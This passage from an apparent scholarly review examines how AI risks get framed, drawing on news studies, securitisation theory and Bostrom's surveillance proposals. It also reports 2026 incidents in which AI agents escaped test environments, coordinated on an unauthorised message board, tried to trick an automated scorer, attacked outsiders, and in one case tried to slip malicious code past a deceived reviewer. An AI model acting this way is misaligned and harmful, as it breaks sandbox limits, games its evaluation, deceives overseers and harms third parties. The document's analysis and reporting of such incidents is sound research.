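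Journalists' priorities were different again. About half of the articles on negative effects (50.6%) mentioned societal risks, such as job losses and political manipulation, and 32.9% mentioned legal risks and risks to rights, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Only 7.2% mentioned existential risks and 1.9% environmental risks. Coverage of existential risk was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0%, and lowest in Africa, where 55.6% of the articles mentioned societal risks. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% versus 6.8%).

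Small regional differences deserve little weight here. The sample includes only outlets that publish in English, and the researchers could not retrieve most of the articles they had identified, often because of paywalls. The model also sorted some categories badly, and it did so poorly on structure and power that Allaham and colleagues dropped that category from the comparison. They therefore cannot tell how often the press worries about the issue that matters most to critics of AI safety. Frequent coverage also does not make a harm serious. News coverage shows that another reasonable list was possible, but somebody still has to decide whether a danger belongs on it because it is common, severe, irreversible or unjust.

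Jenny Domino, a legal scholar, and Jen Weedon, a researcher at Columbia University, argue in *Who Is AI Risk For?* (2026) that institutions build such lists for their own purposes rather than merely to record what is there, and that a list's design affects where readers look for solutions. A list organised around AI systems tends to lead them to technical safeguards, while one organised by cause may lead them to a supplier, a customer or a manager who could have acted differently.

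A threshold then determines when a category of risk creates a duty to act. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI began to require automated monitoring of its models' written reasoning in all training and testing that involves tools. The rule applies to any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the breach. In support of the rule, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) cites a later check in which the company found that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But evidence that monitoring works does not determine where the threshold should be. OpenAI chose its own model as the benchmark and expected staff to pause work if they could not show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts was false. A more cautious company could choose a weaker model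 and a shorter time. Governments face a similar choice when they use computing power to decide which models to regulate.

Loss of control appeared in official speeches and bills long before this incident. Bareis and colleagues describe part of how this happened. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, gathered signatures for a statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, repeated the warning to the European Parliament that September. The center also helped to draft California's SB 1047, which referred to models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". In October 2024 the Commission appointed Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist prominent in AI safety, to chair one of the working groups on its code of practice for general-purpose AI.

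Helping to draft a bill is stronger evidence of influence than a similarity between two texts, although the governor's veto shows that this influence had limits. Bareis and colleagues are less convincing when they add that Andreessen's and the investor Peter Thiel's ties to Vice President JD Vance helped bring existential risk to the centre of American policy. Andreessen's manifesto attacks the focus on existential risk, and Oldenburg and Papyshev observe that the Trump administration moved towards accelerating AI development.

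At each of these steps, people made choices that the evidence did not settle, and at several steps those people came from the safety community. In this sense, premise 2 holds for loss of control. But the community did not control the outcome, and its influence does not mean the danger is imaginary.

### A risk can be selected and still be real

The 1986 explosion of the space shuttle *Challenger* illustrates this realist reply. Engineers at the company that supplied its booster rockets had warned that the rubber seals might fail in the cold, and on the evening before the launch they argued for hours against going ahead. Managers overruled them. A sociologist could truthfully point out that a small group of specialists had picked out the danger, that they knew far more about seals than about other parts of the shuttle, and that they had little data on how the seals behaved in freezing weather.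 But these facts did not make the seals any less likely to fail.

Price uses the case to defend a general rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. A hospital accepts many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one is much worse. For the same reason, he argues, anyone who wants to set aside warnings of extinction carries the heavier burden of proof. To the complaint that nobody has objective probabilities for AI, he replies that risk managers often have to rely on rough expert judgments. Another objection is that the rule would let anyone block anything by imagining a terrible enough outcome. Price considers this objection reasonable in general but irrelevant here, because AI experts give probabilities that are far from tiny.

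Price's rule is a good reason to investigate loss of control, but it doesn't settle how much money the investigation should receive, what governments should ban or who should be in charge. Price advises listening to experts "insofar as you can tell who they are", and critics of AI safety are arguing about who the experts are. The rule also applies to more dangers than the one he had in mind. If rapid advances in AI could put lasting, unaccountable power in the hands of a few companies, that would also be a very large harm, and critics of such power could claim the same low bar for attention.

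Events in July 2026 strengthened the realist case. During an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents escaped the environment meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs an online repository of AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that outside investigators identified 1,200 agents that had communicated through an unauthorised message board, 700 of which took part in the attack. OpenAI learned of its role about a week after the attack peaked.

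The British incident came later in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and to deceive the person reviewing it. The reviewer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

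Both cases show that capable agents can take sustained, harmful action against outsiders without human direction, and that their operators may notice late. After July 2026, it is no longer reasonable to treat every form of lost control as speculation. The Karlsruhe literature review, completed in 2025, needs correcting on this point.

It is still unclear how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use, because both organisations had switched off safeguards that the public versions have. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. AISI had deliberately allowed internet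 access and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. It had also set some tasks up wrongly, which led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the intended limits.

The institute said in its incident report that it could not tell when the agent understood that its actions were real, or to what extent the agent believed it was in a fictional test. Even if the agent knew its actions were real, the incident is far from showing that AI could seize power or cause extinction, which would require much greater abilities and the failure of many more defences.

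### Who investigates, and what counts as the cause

OpenAI's inquiry illustrates how one party can hold the power to define a real danger. The company asked METR and Redwood Research, another safety research organisation, to investigate only the period from 7 to 13 July, although its agents had begun leaving messages for one another in May. The three investigators worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They state that, except where they note otherwise, the company's redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions.

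Despite these limits, the investigators corrected a common account of what happened. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning. News reports had often said the agents broke in to find the answers to their test, but METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Forlini points out that OpenAI did not publish the exact instructions it had given the agents. Investigators who set their own terms might have started in May and asked for those instructions. METR also belongs to the closely connected core of AI safety, so the outside check came from the network whose influence critics question.

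Anthropic reviewed its own record too. It used Claude to examine 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, confirmed four incidents in tests built by one partner, and found no others as severe. In all four, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Few outsiders could search so much material, so for now companies have the best evidence about their own failures. METR has counted 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to lead or review inquiries into the worst incidents, with access to the models and their training data.

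Domino and Weedon draw a different lesson from the Hugging Face breach, arguing that much discussion of AI risk treats it as an objective property of the model. This makes managing the risk the responsibility of the companies that make the models and the technical experts who test them. Headlines encouraged this reading, such as "OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup" from the German broadcaster DW (Fatimah 2026). Domino and Weedon write that such language draws attention away from design choices, weak governance and the rights of the people affected. They add that the outside investigators excluded governance from their scope but still described several human decisions that had contributed to the breach.

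Domino and Weedon's argument depends on two easily confused senses of "responsibility". A company can be made to answer for the harm its tests cause, or it can be trusted to decide what went wrong and what would count as a repair. They are worried about the second, which gives the company authority. A law could make the company answer for harm without giving it that authority, for example by requiring an inquiry that the company neither commissions nor limits.

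The official accounts also focused less on the model than the headlines did. AISI lists its open internet connection and its lack of live monitoring among the causes, and OpenAI admits that staff had seen disallowed internet access in late May and that some early signals should have prompted a faster response. Both accounts contain little about what an injured third party could claim, which supports the complaint about rights.

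People who agreed on the basic facts still disagreed about the remedy. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" and promised tighter isolation, more monitoring and more alignment research. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, thought it might be the last such warning anyone gets. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, thought the breach showed that no company working in secret could solve AI safety and that every defender needed broad access to AI. After the British test, Anthropic called for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). More evidence could show which remedies prevent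 attacks, but people would still have to decide how far to trust companies and whether a safer system is worth having if fewer people can use or inspect it.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics argue that focusing on existential risk draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and bad working conditions. The claim can refer to what the public worries about, what journalists cover, or where officials and funders put their time and money. Researchers have tested the claim about the public most carefully.

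Hoes and Gilardi ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first surveyed 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how large their impact would be, although not every study used all three measures.

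People in every group considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms more likely. Reading about existential risk made them rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms, and in the first study it made them rate AI as more capable of causing those harms, by 0.18 points.

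One result did suggest distraction. In the second study, the existential headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the result fell just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. The effect disappeared in the larger third study. Together, the three experiments are good evidence against the strong version of the claim, that frightening headlines push present harms out of people's minds. They do not show what years of such coverage might do, because participants read a few short texts and answered soon afterwards.

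Hoes's own summary for the University of Zurich said cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, went further, concluding that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". The experiments do not support that conclusion, because they did not test ministers, grant-makers or editors, whose choices follow different constraints. A citizen can worry about both extinction and discrimination, but a committee with four witnesses to invite or a foundation with a fixed budget has to leave something out.

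Governments may have taken up loss of control for reasons other than public opinion. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation, and that people become more concerned when they hear about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. Von der Leyen nevertheless repeated the warning about extinction within months of its publication. If officials take up a danger because prominent scientists and executives have signed a statement, a survey of voters will not detect that influence. The news study has a similar limit. Existential risk appeared in only about 7% of its articles on AI's negative effects, which makes it hard to argue that the subject crowded out other harms in the English-language press, but ministers may pay more attention to private briefings than to news coverage.

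Budgets would be better evidence, provided that researchers compare them with what would otherwise have happened. Britain's £100 million for its AI taskforce diverted money from present harms only if some of it would otherwise have been spent on them, rather than on subsidies for chip factories or not at all. The evidence is stronger when a company cuts its team working on discrimination while hiring people to study loss of control, though it might have made the cut anyway. Researchers could compare agencies or foundations that made existential risk a priority after 2023 with similar ones that did not, and count the grants, staff and hearings each gave to present harms before and after. This would test whether existential risk draws limited money and official time away from present harms, which surveys of public worries cannot do.

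## Humanity as the thing to be protected

People who warn about losing control of AI say who is threatened as well as what the threat is. The scientists and executives who signed the 2023 extinction statement feared for everyone, not for a particular country, class or industry. International relations scholars have a theory about what can happen when powerful people believe a claim like this.

### Threats, risks and ordinary politics

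Securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures seem justified. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and other members of the "Copenhagen School" developed the theory in the 1990s. For example, a health minister might tell parliament that a new virus endangers the nation and ask for the power to close the borders without a vote. The minister is the speaker, the virus is the threat, and the nation is the "referent object", the thing that supposedly needs protection. Parliament and the public are the audience, and closing the borders is the exceptional measure. If the audience refuses, the attempt to securitise the virus fails.

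Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) point out in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* that successfully presenting something as a security threat shows only that the speaker was persuasive. A virus presented as a threat to a nation's survival may or may not be one. A study of securitisation therefore cannot show how dangerous AI is.

Buzan and Wæver later added macrosecuritisation, in which the referent object is larger than a state and can be as large as humanity. A danger on that scale can give many smaller security policies a common purpose. But they thought states and civilisations are more durable referent objects than humanity, because a state has rivals who sharpen people's sense of who "we" are.

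The 2023 statement has most of the elements the theory describes. The signatories were the speakers, extinction was the threat, humanity was the referent object, and governments were the main audience. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells count it as macrosecuritisation, partly because it placed AI beside nuclear war. Yet the signatories proposed no exceptional measure. They asked for reducing the risk to be a "global priority", which could mean a worldwide ban, a larger research budget or a new office in a ministry, so governments could welcome the warning and decide for themselves how to act on it.

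Government decisions depend partly on whether officials see a threat or a risk, a distinction the international relations scholar Olaf Corry drew in 2012. A threat is a direct and looming cause of harm, while a risk is a condition that makes harm possible later. If an AI model could help somebody design a dangerous virus, an official who sees a threat would look for an enemy, such as a hostile laboratory, and want secrecy and a free hand to stop it. An official who sees a risk would look for weak points, such as companies that sell custom DNA without checking the order, and want screening and safety margins. In ordinary politics, officials would weigh the cost of screening against the value of cheap medical research and settle on a compromise.

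Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells recommend describing AI in terms of risk because this allows governments to cooperate without a permanent state of emergency. Corry is warier of this language because there will always be some condition that might one day allow harm, whereas an enemy can surrender. If officials treat all such conditions as security problems, security measures can spread much further than anyone intended.

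### Existential security and the reply to it

In *Existential Security*, the Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears (2020) proposed "existential security", which takes humankind as its referent object, the thing to be protected. He started from threats that people themselves create and that could bring down civilisation or end humanity. He reasoned that these are security problems, because security means protecting something from threats to its survival. But national security protects states, and human security, the usual alternative, protects individuals from dangers such as hunger and violence. Sears found both inadequate, and he thought national security could make matters worse, because two states that arm themselves to survive each other may end up endangering everyone.

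In another paper, summarised on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, he argued that technology had already made the change necessary. States still rely on armed force and the balance of power, and neither can protect one country from a disaster that would destroy them all. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, applies the idea to nuclear weapons and adds an argument that should appeal to a nationalist. If existential security fails, so does national security, because the purpose of national security is to ensure the nation's survival.

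In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) welcomed Sears's work for making explicit ideas about security that existential risk researchers had taken for granted. Tom Hobson belonged to a Cambridge centre for existential risk research, so this criticism came partly from within the field. But he and Corry doubted that humanity could simply replace the nation as the thing to be protected.

Critics first object to the word "humanity" because it groups together people who are not equally exposed to extreme dangers and did not contribute equally to them. A subsistence farmer, for example, bears the risks of AI without profiting from them as a shareholder in an AI company does. In the past, people who claimed to act for humanity or civilisation also often classed others as savages who belonged with nature.

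Before anyone can secure humanity, somebody has to decide what humanity is, what endangers it and which measures are acceptable. Hobson and Corry draw on Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception. On this view, a person or body that makes such decisions for the species takes on something like a sovereign's power.

Hobson and Corry also argue that security practice comes from the nation-state. From about 1940, especially in the United States, institutions of "national security" replaced ministries of war, and the modern idea of security developed with them. That idea included assumptions about sovereignty, emergency and a division between "us" and "them". Sears thought that the logic of security stayed the same whatever was being protected. Hobson and Corry reply that applying that logic to the planet may bring in the state's methods too.

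The last premise is that the world is still divided into many unequal states, so everyone who speaks for humanity does so from a position within that division. Hobson and Corry conclude that existential security could become the work of a "global security elite" that acts within existing international hierarchies and extends them.

They describe this as a danger, but their short paper gives no example of it happening. Their argument about authority also moves too quickly, because in securitisation theory a speaker gains nothing until an audience agrees. Humanity has no parliament or army, so the audience that counts is whichever governments have the means to act. This makes the conclusion more plausible in one respect, since an expert who wants results has to persuade the American or Chinese government before the Kenyan one. But the expert may still end up with very little power, because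 a government can accept the warning and ignore the person who gave it.

The step about the nation-state is stronger, though it is more an objection to "security" than to "humanity". The ozone treaty dealt with a danger to the whole planet through ordinary regulation, without emergency powers. Someone who accepts everything Hobson and Corry say about security could still want a global policy on AI, if it worked more like that treaty.

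### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom describes in more detail what protecting humanity might involve in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would want to cause mass destruction and could not be deterred. In today's population, that would be more than 8,000 people, each able to destroy a city.

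The hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals before they act, states have no reliable way to solve the gravest problems between them, and people have very diverse motives, including a few who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade.

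Bostrom concludes that only much stronger policing and global governance could give general protection. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI watches the recordings, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. If a single person could start a pandemic that killed billions, every country would need similarly strong controls. One that refused because its constitution protected privacy would be a "delinquent" state, like a failed state that shelters pirates. The necessary global authority could come from strong international institutions. But for the purposes of the hypothesis, he adds, a single superpower would be enough if it were so dominant that it could impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency.

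Hobson and Corry regard Bostrom's paper as the most dramatic sign so far of where uncritical thinking about security may lead, and it fits their argument closely. The Panopticon would police the whole world as a national force polices a country, and a dominant superpower would plainly extend existing hierarchies. Bostrom limits the new policing powers to acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, but he wants that majority among both the population and "power-weighted domestic stakeholders."

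Early in the paper, Bostrom writes that the European inventions behind ocean travel and conquest could count as a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, but that humanity as a whole has not yet drawn one. Under his definitions, a catastrophe can destroy whole societies and enrich others without counting as a catastrophe for humanity.

Bostrom does not recommend the Panopticon. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says the hypothesis gives one reason to strengthen surveillance and global governance, but other reasons may outweigh it. One danger he mentions is that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion. Another is that a captured world government might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He suggests starting with narrower measures, such as tracking dangerous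 materials in biology laboratories.

Some of the solutions he considers would not favour the strong. If a new technology made a nuclear first strike safe for the attacker, he thinks the obvious answer would be to dismantle all nuclear weapons under intrusive inspection. That would take away the main privilege that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises. The hypothesis could therefore support either removing one of the world's steepest hierarchies or putting a single superpower at the top of it. It gives no grounds for choosing between these outcomes, although the people who would have to live under the result have good reason to care which one is chosen.

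Bostrom's older idea of a singleton, a single decision-maker at the top of the world order, has the same gap, since the term covers both a democratic world government and a dictatorship. The concept can be used to ask whether coordination under a singleton could prevent extinction, but it leaves open the political questions of who would run it and who could remove them.

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised this way of thinking from inside the field. Cremer worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and Kemp at the Cambridge centre where Hobson was later based. They observed that, on Bostrom's definitions, an existential catastrophe includes any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity". If people lived sustainably and fairly for another billion years without major technical progress, that future would belong in the same category as extinction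 by nuclear war. The thing to be protected is then a potential future as much as the people alive now, and somebody has to say what that future should contain.

According to Cremer and Kemp, the usual answer to what should be protected comes from an uncommon set of beliefs: transhumanism, strong longtermism and total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the largest sum of well-being, regardless of who enjoys it. They cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the wider family of theories to which utilitarianism belongs. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% were men. Cremer and Kemp feared that these assumptions were especially open to "securitisation and misuse". Hobson and Corry credit them with noticing that Bostrom's 2019 paper treats risks as if they were threats, because it considers exceptional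 measures against conditions that might allow a catastrophe. In the later book version, *Democratising Risk* (2024), Cremer and Kemp complain that the dominant approach is framed in terms of humanity as a whole but matches the interests of elites who contribute to the danger.

The surveys are weak evidence about AI safety, since few people in the field today belong to a transhumanist association. Cremer and Kemp also accept that an unrepresentative view may be correct. And people can want to prevent extinction without having an opinion about life a billion years from now. The objection matters most when protection requires sacrifices. A voter who wants her grandchildren to survive might accept inspections of AI laboratories but refuse to wear a tag. If an official also counts trillions of possible future people, which the voter never agreed to, almost any restriction can appear worthwhile.

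### Would everyone share the disaster?

Hobson and Corry argue that "humanity" hides unequal exposure to risk. The obvious reply is that extinction would kill everyone, shareholders and farmers alike. For extinction itself, this reply fully answers their argument.

Even if extinction would kill everyone, the claims about unequal blame and authority still apply. A few companies and governments would have built the system, and people who share a danger can disagree about who should handle it. Many of the disasters in this literature also stop short of extinction. Bostrom's threshold of 15% of the world's population is about 1.2 billion people, all of whom could live outside the rich countries. Protective measures also burden people unequally. For example, the same camera is a greater burden in a country where the police answer to a dictator than in one with independent courts.

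In his 2015 lectures on the human condition, which Hobson and Corry discuss, the historian Dipesh Chakrabarty hoped that people could find a shared human standpoint prior to politics, an "epochal consciousness", and from it the unity that global dangers require. Such a standpoint, if it exists, would answer the premise that everyone who speaks for humanity speaks for only part of it. Hobson and Corry think it might be desirable, but they argue that every account of the common interest already contains somebody's particular interests. They are more doubtful because of past violence committed in humanity's name.

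They are probably right that no such standpoint comes before politics, but a weaker form of Chakrabarty's case can survive. People can use an idea that began with another group, even if that group never meant to help them. In 2017, 122 governments without nuclear weapons voted for a treaty to ban them, arguing that their use would be a catastrophe for all humanity. These governments were speaking for the species against the world's most powerful states, so it is hard to describe their effort as the work of a global security elite. But no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty, and the claim to speak for humanity has not removed the weapons.

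Neither reply addresses the premise that security practice comes from the nation-state. If that premise is correct, a campaign to protect humanity may end up protecting one country. This possibility can be tested against some history.

### From humanity to the nation

Sears's doctoral dissertation, whose abstract appears in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, asked why states so often fail to take extraordinary action against threats to humankind. He studied the attempt to put atomic energy under international control between 1942 and 1946, the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention between 1968 and 1972, and AI since 2014. In each case, a story about the survival of humanity competed with one about the survival of the nation. The great powers could reach agreement when the story about humanity prevailed, but when the national story did, they feared their rivals more than the shared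 danger.

Sears named three conditions that affect which account of a threat prevails: the stability of the balance of power, the strength and interests of the domestic groups that describe it, and the beliefs of political leaders. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) reached a compatible result in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, which examines nuclear weapons and climate change. They found that policymakers who work in a system of separate states tend to "eternalize" global threats.

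AI researchers like to recall the atomic case. Bostrom tells how the physicist Leo Szilard, alarmed by his own idea of a nuclear chain reaction, helped bring the danger to President Roosevelt's attention. Many scientists justified working on the bomb by the fear that Nazi Germany would get it first, but they kept working after Germany's defeat. Szilard then failed to persuade the government to demonstrate the weapon over an empty area. After the war, many of the scientists favoured international control, but by then they could not control the decisions. They had real influence while their warning suited a state at war, but lost most of it when they asked that state to give something up.

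The biological case is harder to describe as a simple contest between humanity and the nation, because national self-interest helped to produce a treaty that served everyone. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells observe that states gave up biological weapons for the sake of their own security before they negotiated the convention. The United States ended its programme to make adversaries less likely to acquire such weapons, and the world became safer as a result. The success was incomplete, since the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing. These three cases, one of them unfinished, can show how rivalry defeats cooperation, but they are too few to establish how often that happens.

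In AI, the best-known national version is "Situational Awareness", a long essay from June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI and later founded an AI investment firm. He expected superintelligence within about a decade and argued that the United States must reach it before China. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that the essay treats the "free world" as the thing to protect and America, its representative, as the country under threat.

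Some people in the AI safety community used Sears's theory to criticise the essay. They pointed out that Aschenbrenner makes China the enemy when he could have chosen uncontrolled AI, and that he dismisses a pause in development with very little argument. They also thought the essay might help cause the race it predicts. If officials in both countries believe that coming second means ruin, each country will speed up regardless of the other's plans.

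Aschenbrenner defends a national lead by arguing that a country one or two years ahead could spend an extra six months making superintelligence safe, while a country only two months ahead could not. This is a serious argument, and it gives people concerned with safety a reason to want American dominance. But it assumes that the leader would stop to use the time, and the Manhattan Project did not stop after Germany's defeat. The critics also face a difficulty, because Sears's history contains few cases in which great powers agreed to something better. A safety researcher who thinks agreement with China is impossible may support a national project as the least bad choice.

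Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells help distinguish national measures that protect other people from those that endanger them. A government that makes AI companies block help with biological weapons, or makes DNA suppliers screen their orders, protects foreigners as well as its own citizens. Even a rule that American companies must guard their models against Chinese theft could keep those models from terrorists. But a race rewards carelessness, and a state about to lose might even attack its rival's data centres. A simple test is whether a measure would still work if the rival copied it. America and China are both safer if they both screen DNA orders, but they cannot both be two years ahead. Controls on exporting advanced chips, which some people defend on both grounds, are harder to classify.

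### Military AI and the meaning of "safe"

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that the national turn has already changed what counts as safe. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They accuse AI companies and safety organisations of "safety revisionism", or replacing the established methods and terms of safety engineering with vague ones. They say talk of existential risk and an arms race with China helps justify the rapid deployment of military AI systems that older standards would reject.

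They compare AI safety with nuclear engineering, which developed during an actual arms race. Chauncey Starr, a founder of modern risk analysis, worked on the Manhattan Project and supported the bombing of Japan. Yet he held that in a democracy the engineer's job is only to measure a risk, and that society decides how much of it to accept. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of one death a year for every 10,000 people. Engineers could then design a plant to meet a limit they had not set alone.

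A traditional "safety case" works in a similar order. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Regulators certify a type of aircraft against specific requirements, not vehicles in general. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI companies use the same term for general claims, such as that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without saying what probability they would tolerate or what the model is for. They object in particular that Google DeepMind treats safety cases as a source of targets, when their purpose is to show that a system meets targets already set.

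Khlaaf and Myers West also take from Starr a distinction between individual and societal scales of risk, which explains how harm to particular people can be overlooked when the referent object is large. The individual scale counts the harm to each person, while the societal scale gives most weight to disasters that could threaten society as a whole. Starr thought democracies mixed the two, while autocracies and armies leaned towards the societal scale to preserve themselves. If the survival of the nation or the species is at stake, a targeting system that misidentifies a few civilians can seem tolerable, though those civilians would probably judge it on the individual scale.

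Khlaaf and Myers West's criticism of vocabulary is persuasive, because a word that reassures a regulator should mean what the regulator thinks it means. Their claim about who is responsible is less persuasive. They treat companies that sell to the military and organisations that worry about extinction as a single group with the same aim, although some members of the safety community want to halt development altogether. They also describe concern about models acting autonomously against their operators as speculative, a description that is hard to defend after the breaches of July 2026. An engineer could accept their demand for numerical limits and add autonomous attacks to the list of hazards.

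### Who turned safety into security?

Defenders of AI safety can object that governments would have treated AI as a matter of national security anyway. The best evidence for this is in the 25 American texts, or "speech acts", that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analysed. These came from government bodies, technical organisations and experts, and the press. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells labelled passages with 30 codes such as "regulation", "adversary" and "militarization".

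Government bodies emphasised different things depending on their roles. In the 2019 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which mentions China 696 times, "militarization" made up 10.67% of the codings and "regulation" 3.34%. In President Biden's 2023 executive order, the figures were 1.60% and 20.32%. Most of the technical organisations and experts, though not Aschenbrenner, treated humanity as the thing to be protected. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together scientists from several countries, wrote of risks to humanity and called for international governance.

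Two details in these results favour the defenders. The commission's report came out four years before the extinction statement, so American officials did not need that warning to see AI as a contest with China. And across all the texts, the code "catastrophic" appeared with "control" 41 times and with "regulation" 19 times, but never with "militarization". If fear of catastrophe had been used to justify military AI, at least one passage should have had both codes.

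The study cannot settle the matter, because it covers only 25 texts, which the researchers picked themselves. Both researchers also work for an organisation concerned with global catastrophic risks. In addition, a text may influence people who don't repeat its wording. In November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended building AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. The essay may have encouraged the commissioners, or they may already have wanted such a programme.

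The change is easier to follow in Britain, where the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. According to the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), the institute would focus on harms with a clear perpetrator, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and leave out bias and freedom of speech. The center, an American advocacy group, linked the change to two trends. Politicians increasingly saw technology as a form of national power, and some had come to associate "safety" with partisan disputes over emotional harm. In the same week, Vice President Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI.

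In Corry's terms, the British government had shifted its focus from conditions that allow harm towards enemies who cause it. The Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for AI safety, objected that this was like worrying about who flies an aeroplane and ignoring whether the aeroplane works. The defenders' objection would predict this pattern, in which a government makes the change and a safety group protests. Khlaaf and Myers West explain Vance's remark differently. They argue that the AI field had already separated the word "safety" from reliable engineering, which made it easy to dismiss as fussing. That may be true, but Vance rejected the word altogether, so he was hardly using it as cover.

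The institute's later work complicates the defence. It kept testing AI systems for dangerous behaviour after its change of name. By 2026 it was testing whether frontier models would misbehave without any human attacker, and one of its own tests led to the incident that July. It still worked on loss of control, the harm that matters most to the narrow safety community, but no longer focused on bias, which matters a great deal to many of the community's critics. One likely reason is that an AI system that deceives its operators can be presented as a security threat, while a discriminatory welfare program cannot. The British government had its own reasons for emphasising security, but it did not have to build a new institution to do so, because safety researchers had already given it one with the right staff and tests.

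## Safety expertise and the power of AI firms

The companies that build frontier models also employ many of the people who study the models' dangers. Critics think safety expertise helps these companies in several ways. They often don't distinguish these ways from one another, although each needs different evidence.

Safety expertise could add to the power of AI firms in four ways. The first is through dependence. Companies own the models that researchers need to examine, so they can decide who examines them and what the public learns. Evidence of this would appear in contracts, terms of access and redactions. The second is cultural capture, in which officials come to see the subject as the companies do. Showing this would require tracing a company's term or standard into a public rule and finding that officials had passed over a usable alternative. Third, safety rules might keep rivals out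 because only rich companies can afford to comply. The evidence would be compliance costs and a fall in the number of new competitors. Finally, safety work might make continuing to build dangerous systems look legitimate. Showing this would require finding a regulator, investor or employee who would have objected without the safety work.

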